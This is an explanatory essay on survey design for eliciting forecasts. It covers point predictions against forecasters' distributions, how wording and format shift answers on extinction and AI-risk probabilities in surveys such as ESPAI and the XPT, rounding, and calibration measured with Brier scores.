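Respondents asked for a median outcome may give something other than the median. Economists can study this using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Each forecaster gives a single number, or *point prediction*, for economic growth and for inflation, and also divides 100% among ranges of possible values.

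In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared each forecaster's single-number prediction with the probabilities the same forecaster gave. Most of the predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy, with higher growth or lower inflation than the forecaster's own probabilities implied.

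Their method doesn't require guessing how the probability is spread within a range. Say a forecaster gives 20% to growth between 0 and 1%, 50% to growth between 1 and 2%, and 30% to growth between 2 and 3%. The mean would be 1.1% if all the probability were at the bottom of each range, and 2.1% if it were all at the top. A point prediction of 1.8% could therefore be the mean, but one of 2.4% is too favourable, however the probability is spread within the ranges.

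Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, applied the method to 154 quarterly surveys from 1981 to 2019, and did the same for the median and the mode. The table shows the results for the longest-range forecasts, made in the first quarter of one year about the whole of the next.

| Point prediction compared with the forecaster's own | Consistent | Too favourable | Too unfavourable |
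|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, for growth | 76.9% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Median, for growth | 80.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mode, for growth | 87.1% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Mean, for inflation | 78.9% | 16.0% | 5.2% |
| Median, for inflation | 78.7% | 14.5% | 6.7% |
| Mode, for inflation | 80.3% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

For growth, the favourable lean almost disappears when point predictions are compared with the mode. This suggests that many forecasters name the outcome they think most likely. An economist who thinks growth of about 2.5% is most likely but sees a small chance of a deep recession has a mean below 2.5%, so a point prediction of 2.5% looks optimistic. This doesn't fully explain the lean, because for inflation it remains even against the mode. Forecasts for the near future were more consistent. In the last quarter of the year, 92.6% of point predictions for that year's growth agreed with the mean, as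 did 87.0% for inflation.

The cause of the remaining lean is unclear, though a few unusual forecasters or quarters don't explain it. Clements (2010), in *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts*, suggested that some forecasters revise their point predictions when news arrives but leave their old probabilities in place. The later study found no support for this explanation. If old probabilities were the cause, mismatches should be most common where forecasters had barely changed them. But in first-quarter forecasts of the same year's growth, 83% of point predictions were consistent after the smallest revisions to the probabilities, and 75% after the largest.

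Clements also considers whether the task has become too complicated. The survey's inflation ranges narrowed from two percentage points to one in 1992 and to half a point in 2014, and mismatches were roughly twice as common in 2014–19 as in 1981–91. Narrower ranges require more arithmetic, but they also shrink the interval a point prediction must fall within, so mismatches would have risen somewhat even if nobody had found the task harder.

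Clements found that when the single numbers and the probabilities disagreed, the probabilities were generally the inaccurate ones, so a disagreement doesn't show that the single numbers are wishful thinking. *Internal consistency of household inflation expectations* (Zhao, 2023) finds that among ordinary households, too, most people's single number for inflation is close to the centre of their distribution. The match is better among people with more income, education and financial literacy.

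These forecasters answer every quarter and soon learn what happened, but people asked about the year 2100 get no such feedback. Still, if professionals asked for one number often give the most likely one, AI researchers may well do the same. Tariq would then answer "extremely good" instead of "on balance good", and his 35% chance of catastrophe would be even harder to guess from his answer.

### Surveys that come close

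No published survey seems to ask people directly for their median long-run outcome for humanity, and few ask even for the most likely one. Elon University asked a similar question about 2030, whether advancing AI would most likely leave most people better off or reduce human autonomy so much that most people would not be better off. About 63% chose the first answer and 37% the second. The horizon is short, and respondents who expected people to keep their autonomy but gain nothing from AI had no suitable answer. The percentages also don't show how many of the 63% were nearly certain and how many gave the other outcome a 45% chance.

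Other surveys ask for a "best guess" without saying which kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* reports that the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, with 90% confidence by 2040. Asking for both a central date and a late one is good practice, but a best guess could be the mode (the most likely year), the median or the mean. The least-squares gamma curve for Ruth's dates has a mode of about 2036, a median of 2046 and a mean of about 2051.

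An analyst can also calculate a median outcome from an outcome-allocation question. In ESPAI's 2023 round, AI Impacts lists the mean answers as 23% for extremely good, 29% for on balance good, 21% for neutral, 18% for on balance bad and 9% for extremely bad. The two good outcomes total 52%, two percentage points above half, so the pooled median is "on balance good". They also totalled 52% in Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier, but the total was 60% among the most cited authors and 41% among people from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The conference group's pooled median was therefore lower than "on balance good".

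The way answers are pooled can change the result, even with the same 2,704 responses. ESPAI's median answers for the five outcomes were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5%. When these are scaled to total 100%, the two good outcomes have only 47%, so the pooled median is "more or less neutral". It is better to find each person's median outcome and report how many people have each one.

LEAP's forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 allow a similar calculation. In the averages the Forecasting Research Institute published in spring 2026, experts gave a 35% probability to level 9 or above on the Technological Richter Scale and 70% to level 8 or above, so the pooled median is level 8. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it is good or bad.

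### A model item

The median can be calculated from answers to an outcome-allocation question, so a separate median-outcome question is useful mainly in surveys of people who would struggle to divide 100% among five outcomes. The following version, for 2027, adds two questions about the tails.

> How will people be living in 2100? *Much better*: nearly everyone is healthier, safer and freer than the luckiest tenth of people in 2027. *Better*: most lives are better than in 2027, but not by that much. *About the same*. *Worse*: most lives are worse than in 2027. *Catastrophic*: humanity has died out, or nearly everyone lives in misery that nobody can end. Choose the answer in the middle of what you expect, so that a better outcome is about as likely as a worse one. It need not be the most likely answer. What is the chance that things will be *much better*? What is the chance that they will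 be *catastrophic*?

The last description combines extinction and lasting misery so that respondents needn't agree on which is worse. The question covers every cause, from AI to asteroids, so a designer interested only in AI would have to ask also about a world where AI stopped improving and compare the answers. Respondents should first answer a practice question about something familiar, such as what estimate of their commute time would be too short on half of all days and too long on the other half.

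With these descriptions in place of ESPAI's, Tariq would answer "better", 45% and 35%, and Helen "better", 10% and 0%. The two percentages show how their views differ, and they also help identify some people who have misunderstood the main question. "Much better" can be the median only for a person who gives it at least 50%, so if Tariq chooses it because it is his most likely outcome, that answer is inconsistent with his 45%. The survey software can then explain the difference between the median and the most likely outcome and let him answer again, while the organisers keep both answers. To learn how often people confuse the two, the organisers can ask a random half of respondents for the most likely outcome instead. If the two halves give nearly the same answers, even among people who give both extremes a large chance, most respondents are probably ignoring the word "middle".

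## Asking whether humanity will survive

A median-outcome question can't distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 49% one, so researchers who want to measure the risk ask for its probability directly. The answers depend heavily on the wording. One group of American graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% in one format and at 1 in 15 million in another. In 2022, AI researchers gave a higher probability to losing control of AI than to a broader event that includes it.

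### Choosing the event, the cause, the date and the condition

Survey questions about extinction need to define a threshold. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, humanity counted as extinct if its population fell to about 5,000. The analyst Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, suspects that many forecasters were instead picturing a disaster that kills between 99% and 99.99% of people, which would leave at least 800,000 alive. The tournament also asked about a *catastrophe*, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

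Some surveys also count permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again control their own future. ESPAI puts it in the same question as extinction, so a researcher who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to stockpile food and build shelters, which could help people survive a pandemic but wouldn't restore control of their future.

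A question about AI alone also has to specify what counts as caused by AI. If terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus that kills everyone, some respondents will blame AI and others biology. ESPAI's phrase "future AI advances" probably covers this case, but "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" probably doesn't, because the chatbot did what its users wanted.

The deadline in a question can make people look much further apart than they are. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views on AI. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports the results. For AI risk by 2100, the worried group gave 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, and a wider set of bad outcomes that included the loss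 of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30%, close to the worried group's 40%.

Finally, a question may assume that advanced AI will exist. Olga gives a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at every task by 2100. Suppose she thinks that only such machines could destroy humanity, and puts the risk that they will do so by 2100 at 3%. Assuming the machines arrive by then, her risk is 3% ÷ 50%, or 6%. For Ruth, who is 96% sure they will arrive by 2100, the same assumption raises a 3% risk only to 3.1%. The assumption therefore mainly affects the answers of people who expect a long wait.

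### ESPAI's four wordings

In 2023 every ESPAI respondent answered the outcome-allocation question. Each was also randomly assigned one of three direct questions, which all asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows how Grace and colleagues varied the rest of the wording and what people answered.

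| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" impact, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
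| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the figures for the three direct questions in one place as the share of respondents who gave more than 10% and in another as the share who gave 10% or higher. The second description must be right for the question about control, because the share is 51%, the median answer is 10%, and at most half of respondents can answer above the median. It is safer to quote these results as "at least 10%", because many respondents probably wrote exactly 10%.

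Adding the deadline "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two points. Researchers may think that nearly all the danger will come in the first century, which would fit a pooled date of 2047 for machines that can do everything, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Either way, AI Impacts concludes, a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time.

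The gap between the outcome-allocation question and the direct questions is harder to explain. The outcome question had a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the plain question about AI advances. It might be expected to get the highest answers, because it assumes that very powerful machines will exist and its worst category could include disasters short of extinction. The answers could still be consistent if weaker AI might destroy humanity before high-level machine intelligence exists, but few researchers can consider that the main danger. The format is a more likely cause. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to leave room for the other four, while someone answering the direct question sees only the disaster. If that is right, a survey designer can expect lower answers whenever the alternatives appear on the same screen.

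### Why the narrower event got the higher answer

In 2022, the median probability given for human extinction was 10% from failure to control AI but only 5% from AI advances in general. The first figure should be no higher than the second, because extinction caused by failure to control AI is also extinction caused by AI advances. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted this oddity and suggested that it arose because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

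No respondent contradicted themselves, because none saw both questions. Since people tend to choose round numbers, a small difference between groups can move a median from one round number to the next. In 2023, 47% of those asked about AI advances gave at least 10%. If another four in every hundred had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have risen from 5% to 10%.

Chance could also explain the difference in means in 2022, when 149 people answered the question about AI advances, with a mean of 15.7%, and 162 answered the one about control, with a mean of 20.5%. The answers varied so widely that the 4.8-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 2023 survey had more than six times as many answers, and the mean was again higher for the question about control. The gap was 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would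 occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Grace's explanation accounts for the jump in the median, but something else probably makes the narrower event seem more likely.

Psychologists have long known that people can give a specific event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people than another group gave to such a flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake suggests how the flood could happen, which makes it easier to believe in. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" also suggests a cause, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. Showing both questions to the same people would stop most of them from giving the narrower event a higher probability, but it would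 also hide the effect. A designer who wants to measure the effect should show a random half of respondents only one of the two.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The biggest framing effect in this field comes from the XPT's survey of the public. When the organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These were close to the answers from the tournament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the organisers had learned anything by asking the experts.

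The organisers then gave the same people a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in X in the phrase "a 1 in X chance" for each extinction risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

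Asking for percentages may have inflated the original answers. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely, and considers only whole numbers, has to choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is 3,000 times the lifetime risk from lightning. Karger suspects that many people who write a small percentage don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls a podcast interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she answered "Maybe like 15%". She seems to have used 15% to mean "low".

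The list may instead have pulled the answers down. The new medians are just below the chance of a newborn becoming president, as if people had found the rarest event on the list and put extinction slightly below it. When the institute later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left. As Karger says, they may have meant only that the risk is very low. If so, the figure of 1 in 15 million, like the earlier 5%, is not a considered estimate.

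Another of the tournament's questions supports this suspicion. The public's median answer for the year in which humanity will die out was 2500. If we treat that as a 50% date and assume a constant yearly risk, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. That answer is consistent with 1 in 15 million only if almost all the danger begins after 2100. The 1 in 15 million figure is also low for a mammal species. A typical one lasts something like a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any given 78 years. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to see why their risk should be a thousand times lower.

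So the percentages are probably higher than what these people believed, and the later answers are probably lower. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the list, because respondents were also using a new format and answering for the second time. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a good test, in which one group would see rare events listed as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see mostly common events in the "1 in X" form, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the format causes the change, the second group should give the tiny answers. If the rare events cause it, the first group should.

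Nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview in September 2024. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If a new format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, the median expert's 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 1 in 33,000. Grace and colleagues also accept that reference events might affect the answers of the researchers they surveyed. They note, however, that researchers who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. That is weak evidence against the effect,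 because those researchers may have thought more about AI risk because they were already worried about it.

The "1 in X" form can be misread because a larger number means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers, warns that people may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. It recommends keeping the same denominator throughout, and using frequencies instead of percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. For example, a survey could ask for the number of chances in 10,000.

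Morris describes how people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the event. No question format removes this problem, because a survey has to ask about the event. Experiments on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings, may show which formats reduce the error, and early results from one such project suggested that some do better than others.

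### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Rounding 47% to 50% changes an answer by about a sixteenth, but rounding 0.2% to 1% multiplies it by five, and rounding 0.2% to 0% reports a small risk as impossible. Grace reports that 25% of researchers in ESPAI's 2022 round gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. The XPT's forecasters had months to think and had to give reasons. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that only 5 of 157 of them gave exactly zero for extinction by 2100, and 7 of 163 for extinction caused by AI. An extremely bad outcome is not the same event as extinction, but it seems likely that many of the researchers' zeros meant "too small to bother with".

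Such zeros hardly affect the mean. If the 25% who answered zero all believed the risk was 0.4%, correcting their answers would raise the mean by a tenth of a percentage point. The zeros don't affect the median either, provided these respondents' true beliefs are below it. Rounding by respondents near the middle does affect the median, because the median can then take only a few values. If beliefs drifted up from 5% to 10% over several years, the median might stay at 5% for most of that time and then jump to 10%.

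Rounding can also make a median look more precise than it is. If 40 people in a sample of 100 write exactly 5%, and the median lies well inside those answers, almost any similar sample will also have a median of 5%, so the confidence interval will be very narrow. The beliefs behind those rounded answers might still lie anywhere from 3% to 7%. A reader of the XPT results noticed that the intervals for total extinction risk were surprisingly narrow, and another suggested that rounded answers were one reason.

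Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a remedy in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). They infer how coarsely a person rounds from all the percentages that person gives, then replace each answer with a range. An answer of 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5% if the person uses only multiples of 5, and an answer of 50% becomes 25% to 75% if the person uses only 0, 50 and 100. ESPAI's respondents give enough percentages for an analyst to do this, and publishing a median as "between 2.5% and 7.5%" would be more honest than publishing it as 5%.

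Answers of 50% are also hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who give this answer mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. Reading their answers as probabilities does little harm on a question about tomorrow's weather, but on a question about extinction it makes people who don't know appear to be forecasting an alarmingly high risk.

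Suppose 100 people answer the survival question. Thirty put the risk of extinction at 1%, forty at 5%, twenty at 10%, and ten at 50% because they have no idea. Those last ten answers raise the mean from 4.8% to 9.3% but leave the median at 5%. This might be one reason why the mean answer to ESPAI's question about AI advances is three times the median. But some researchers sincerely think the risk is 50% or more, and deleting their answers would be as misleading as counting "I don't know" as an estimate of 50%.

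Organisers can ask people what they meant by an answer of 50%. Interviewers for the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, have asked people who gave a 50% chance of living to a certain age whether they think living that long and dying sooner are about equally likely, or whether they are just unsure. A simpler method is to explain the scale beforehand. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains in its instructions that an event with a probability of 50% is as likely to happen as not, and that 0% means it is certain never to occur. This should discourage people from answering 0% or 50% carelessly.

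### Comparing surveys with different wordings

The table lists the main results, two of which come from surveys of the American public. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about extinction caused by AI.

| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
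|---|---|---|---|
| US public (Coleman and colleagues) | Extinction, any cause | This century | 5% |
| US graduates (XPT, percentages) | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 5% |
| Experts (XPT) | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| US public (Rethink Priorities) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | about 15% |
| US graduates (XPT, percentages) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
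| AI experts (XPT) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI, 2023) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |

The public and the experts give almost the same probability of extinction from any cause. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because the graduates who said 5% later said 1 in 15 million. People may simply write 5% when they think a terrible event is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

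For AI alone, the medians range from 0.38% to about 15%, and surveys of the public produced both 2% and 15%. The Rethink Priorities figure for AI is three times Coleman and colleagues' figure for all causes. As in 2022, people asked about the narrower event gave it a higher probability than other people gave the broader one, but the gap is larger here. Naming AI may again have given respondents a story to imagine. The samples and questionnaires also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording.

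Even within the Rethink Priorities survey, the "typical answer" could be about 1%, the most common answer, or about 15%, the median. Half the sample put the risk at around 15% or higher. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure, but a chart of all the answers would prevent either from misleading readers.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that months of discussion barely changed this. In percentage points, the two groups were closest on nuclear war, to which the experts gave a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.074%. But the ratio between their estimates was similar for both dangers, at about 7 to 1 for nuclear war and 8 to 1 for AI. The experts therefore appear to have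 a particular fear of AI only when the gap is measured in percentage points. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss depends on the probability itself and not on its ratio to another group's estimate.

Questions that don't ask for percentages can give different results. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. About 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI or robots. By contrast, both groups in the XPT thought AI was at least five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Picking from a list shows which dangers come to mind, but someone who picks nuclear war may think the chance of it causing extinction is 40% or 0.001%. Asking whether a disaster is "plausible" also leaves the probability unclear. Grace and colleagues cite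 a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of the other 64% may have given it a 5% chance and considered that too low to be plausible.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how high the risk of extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The typical answer was around 30%, well above the 5% that people thought the risk was. This second question makes the first more useful. Even if both numbers are vague, someone who puts the risk at 5% wants preventing extinction to come first if their threshold is 1%, but not if it is 30%. The comparison works only if both answers are in the same format, since showing people a list of rare events might lower their threshold as much as their estimate. Nobody seems to have tested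 that. If both did fall together, the 750,000-fold change in the XPT would matter much less for policy than it appears to.

### A model item

The following question is for a 2027 survey of researchers or the public.

> 0% means something is impossible, and 50% means it is as likely to happen as not. If you have no idea, choose "don't know" instead of 50%. *Extinction* means no humans are alive. *Loss of control* means people are alive, but AI systems make all the important decisions and people can never take that power back. What is the chance that, by the end of 2100, humanity has become extinct from any cause? What is the chance that it has become extinct but would have survived without AI? What is the chance that loss of control has happened and people are still alive? For each, first choose a range: *0%*, *above 0% but below 0.01%*, *0.01% to 0.1%*, *0.1% to 1%*, *1% to 10%* or *above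 10%*. Then type your best single figure, using decimals if you need them.

Beside each percentage, the screen should show the equivalent number of chances in 10,000, so that 1% appears as 100 and 0.01% as 1. The ranges follow a suggestion by Stan Pinsent, who also commented on Morris, that people should choose the order of magnitude before the exact figure. They make it as easy to choose 0.05% as 5%, without listing examples, such as lightning deaths and presidents, that could influence the answer. But the ranges may also influence answers, since some people will assume that the middle of any list is the normal answer. A random half of respondents should therefore see only a box that accepts decimals. If the medians of the two halves differ by a factor of ten, the organisers should publish both and say that the survey can't determine the order of magnitude.

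Under the wording "would have survived without AI", the case of the terrorists and their chatbot counts if they couldn't have made the virus without it. The question doesn't assume that advanced AI will exist. If the survey also includes a date question, researchers can calculate each respondent's conditional risk by division, as in Olga's case, provided the respondent thinks the danger comes only from machines that meet the date question's definition.

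Ruth might answer 4% for extinction from any cause, 2% for extinction that AI made possible, and 1% for loss of control. The last two outcomes can't both be true in 2100, so their probabilities add up to 3%, the answer she gave when one question covered both. If she had put 5% on extinction due to AI and 4% on extinction from any cause, the software would show a note that the first is part of the second and let her change either answer. The survey should also ask anyone who types exactly 50% whether they mean that the event is as likely as not or that they are unsure. The organisers can then report the mean with and without the people who were unsure, along with the median and the shares who gave at least 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

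## Measuring calibration and asking people to rate their own

Ruth's 10% by 2032 and her 3% for the loss of humanity's future would deserve more attention if her probabilities usually matched what happens. She thinks that only about 70% of the things she gives an 80% chance come true. Organisers can check this opinion with a quiz, but a quiz short enough to fit in a survey shows very little about any one person.

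### Drawing the curve

Suppose the organisers show Ruth 20 statements, such as "Indonesia has more people than Brazil", and ask her for the chance that each is true. She gives 80% to ten of them and 30% to the other ten. Six of the statements she gave 80% are true, as are three of those she gave 30%.

To draw a *calibration curve*, the organisers group Ruth's answers by the probability she stated, work out what share of each group is true, and plot that share against the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. Ruth's point for 30% is on the diagonal, and her point for 80% is 20 percentage points below it.

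A point below the diagonal is a sign of overconfidence at high probabilities, but at low probabilities the sign is a point above it. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance to events that happen 25% of the time is too sure that they won't happen. An overconfident person's curve is therefore flatter than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle.

Most people give varied probabilities, such as 70%, 75% and 78%, so an analyst has to group nearby answers into bins, such as 65% to 75%. Wide bins hide detail in the calibration curve, while narrow ones contain so few answers that the curve becomes noisy.

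### The Brier score and its three parts

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual single-number score in 1950, for weather forecasts. If *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, then

> Brier score = average of (*p* − *x*)²

Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25. Ruth's score works out like this:

| Stated chance | Result | Answers | Penalty for each | Total |
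|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | True | 6 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 80% | False | 4 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 30% | True | 3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 30% | False | 7 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The total is 4.90, and dividing by 20 gives 0.245.

People minimize their expected penalty under this score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If Ruth thinks a statement is 70% likely, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she answers 70%, 0.30 if she answers 100% to look decisive, and 0.25 if she answers 50% to avoid committing herself.

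In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. Let *n* be the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number of answers, *o* the share of statements in the group that came true, and *b* the *base rate*, the share of all statements that came true.

> Brier score = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*p* − *o*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The sums run over the groups. Ruth has two groups of ten, and nine of the 20 statements are true, so *b* is 45%. The parts are:

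- Miscalibration: ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0.020
- Discrimination, which lowers the score: ½ × (0.6 − 0.45)² + ½ × (0.3 − 0.45)² = 0.0225
- Base rate: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

The three parts combine to give 0.020 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.245. Miscalibration measures how far the points are from the diagonal. Discrimination measures how well Ruth separates true statements from false ones, whatever numbers she attaches to them. The base-rate part depends only on the statements. The split is exact when all the stated probabilities in a group are the same, and approximate when the analyst groups different probabilities into bins.

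Now suppose Karim answers 45% to all 20 statements. Exactly 45% are true, so he is perfectly calibrated and his miscalibration is zero. His discrimination is also zero, because he gave every statement the same probability, and his score is 0.2475. Ruth scores slightly better despite being badly calibrated. If she had written 60% wherever she wrote 80%, she would have kept all her discrimination and scored 0.225. A survey that reported only calibration would rank Karim first, although his answers don't show which statements about Indonesia are more likely to be true.

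Because of the base-rate part, Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a blog post by a regular entrant in forecasting contests, lists scores and places from nine of them. A score of 0.17 came 31st of 842 in one quarter of 2023, while a worse score of 0.20 came 17th of 1,002 in a quarter of 2024, presumably because the 2024 questions were harder. For the same reason, a survey organiser who gives two groups different quizzes can't compare their Brier scores.

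### Four ways to ask for a self-rating

The simplest item is a scale on which people rate how well they judge their own certainty. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, 21% of respondents said they were "very comfortable" with calibration as a skill, 53% "sorta comfortable" and 26% not at all comfortable. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, so its readers know the term. Most people don't, and even those who do may mean different things by "comfortable", just as people differ over what "likely" means.

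A second option is to ask respondents how they rank against the others. This has a built-in check, because half of any group must be in its bottom half. The same forum has asked readers who reported an IQ how likely it was to be higher than most other respondents' IQs. If they placed themselves correctly on the whole, the average answer should be about 50%. It was 47% in 2023 and 54% in 2024. Only 62 people answered in 2024, so an error of four points could easily be chance.

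Organisers can also ask people to predict their score, with a question such as "How many of these 20 did you get right?" Ruth's question about things she gives 80% is of this type. If she believes that only 70% of such things happen, she has a reason to call them 70% likely instead. By giving any answer except 80%, she in effect admits that she would like to correct her other answers. She may have been rounding or not have thought about it until then. It would be sensible to show her the earlier answers again and let her change them.

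Finally, people can rate their confidence in one particular answer. If the question is about a fact, the rating is an ordinary probability that the organisers can check. The rating's meaning is much less clear when the answer is itself a probability.

### Sure of a 1% chance

In July 2018, 395 American online workers typed their estimates of the chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. After each estimate, they rated their confidence in it on a slider from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure".

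| Extinction within | Median estimate | Median confidence | Most common confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 80 | 100 |
| 100 years | 5% | 65 | 100 |
| 500 years | 20% | 57 | 100 |

The organiser had expected low confidence because people in a few earlier interviews had been very unsure. In the survey, total certainty was the most common answer for all three periods. Yet 49 people wrote unprompted in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

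The survey can't show whether this confidence was justified, and it is hard to tell what respondents were confident about. Someone who put the risk within 100 years at 1%, for example, was then asked how confident they were that the chance was 1%. An answer of 100 might mean that no evidence could change their estimate, or that they were sure humans would survive. About a third of respondents put the risk within 50 years at 0%, and many of them probably used the confidence slider to repeat that humans would survive. This would also explain why confidence fell as the period grew longer and the estimates moved away from zero.

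A more useful follow-up would be to ask, "If you spent a week reading about this, what two numbers would your answer probably end up between?" Someone who has never considered the subject can reply "between 0.1% and 20%" without contradicting their original answer of 1%. Organisers could test those ranges by giving a random half of respondents something to read and asking again.

### Putting a quiz in the survey

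LessWrong's surveys have included calibration items for more than a decade. In 2012, readers guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and gave the probability that their guess was within 20 years of the correct answer, 1701. The table shows some of the confidence bins.

| Stated chance of being right | People | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | 183 | 15% |
| 25–35% | 225 | 11% |
| 45–55% | 118 | 17% |
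| 65–75% | 34 | 26% |
| 85–95% | 20 | 60% |
| 95–100% | 23 | 86% |

The curve is almost flat up to 50% and climbs steeply after that. People who were nearly certain mostly knew the date, while everyone less confident was more or less guessing, whether they said 10% or 50%. On average, readers gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, and about 16% were.

All of this apparently terrible overconfidence comes from one question. Bayesian statistics feels modern, which may be why the median guess was 1780. A question about somebody who sounds as old as he is might have made the same people look underconfident. The 2024 survey shows how bad this problem can get. Readers estimated the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo and gave themselves an average chance of 20% of being within a tenth of the true figure, 882. If they had been well calibrated, nearly 50 of the 240 should have succeeded,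 but none did. Their answers to one question are closer to a sample of one than a sample of 240, because whatever misleads one reader is likely to mislead the rest.

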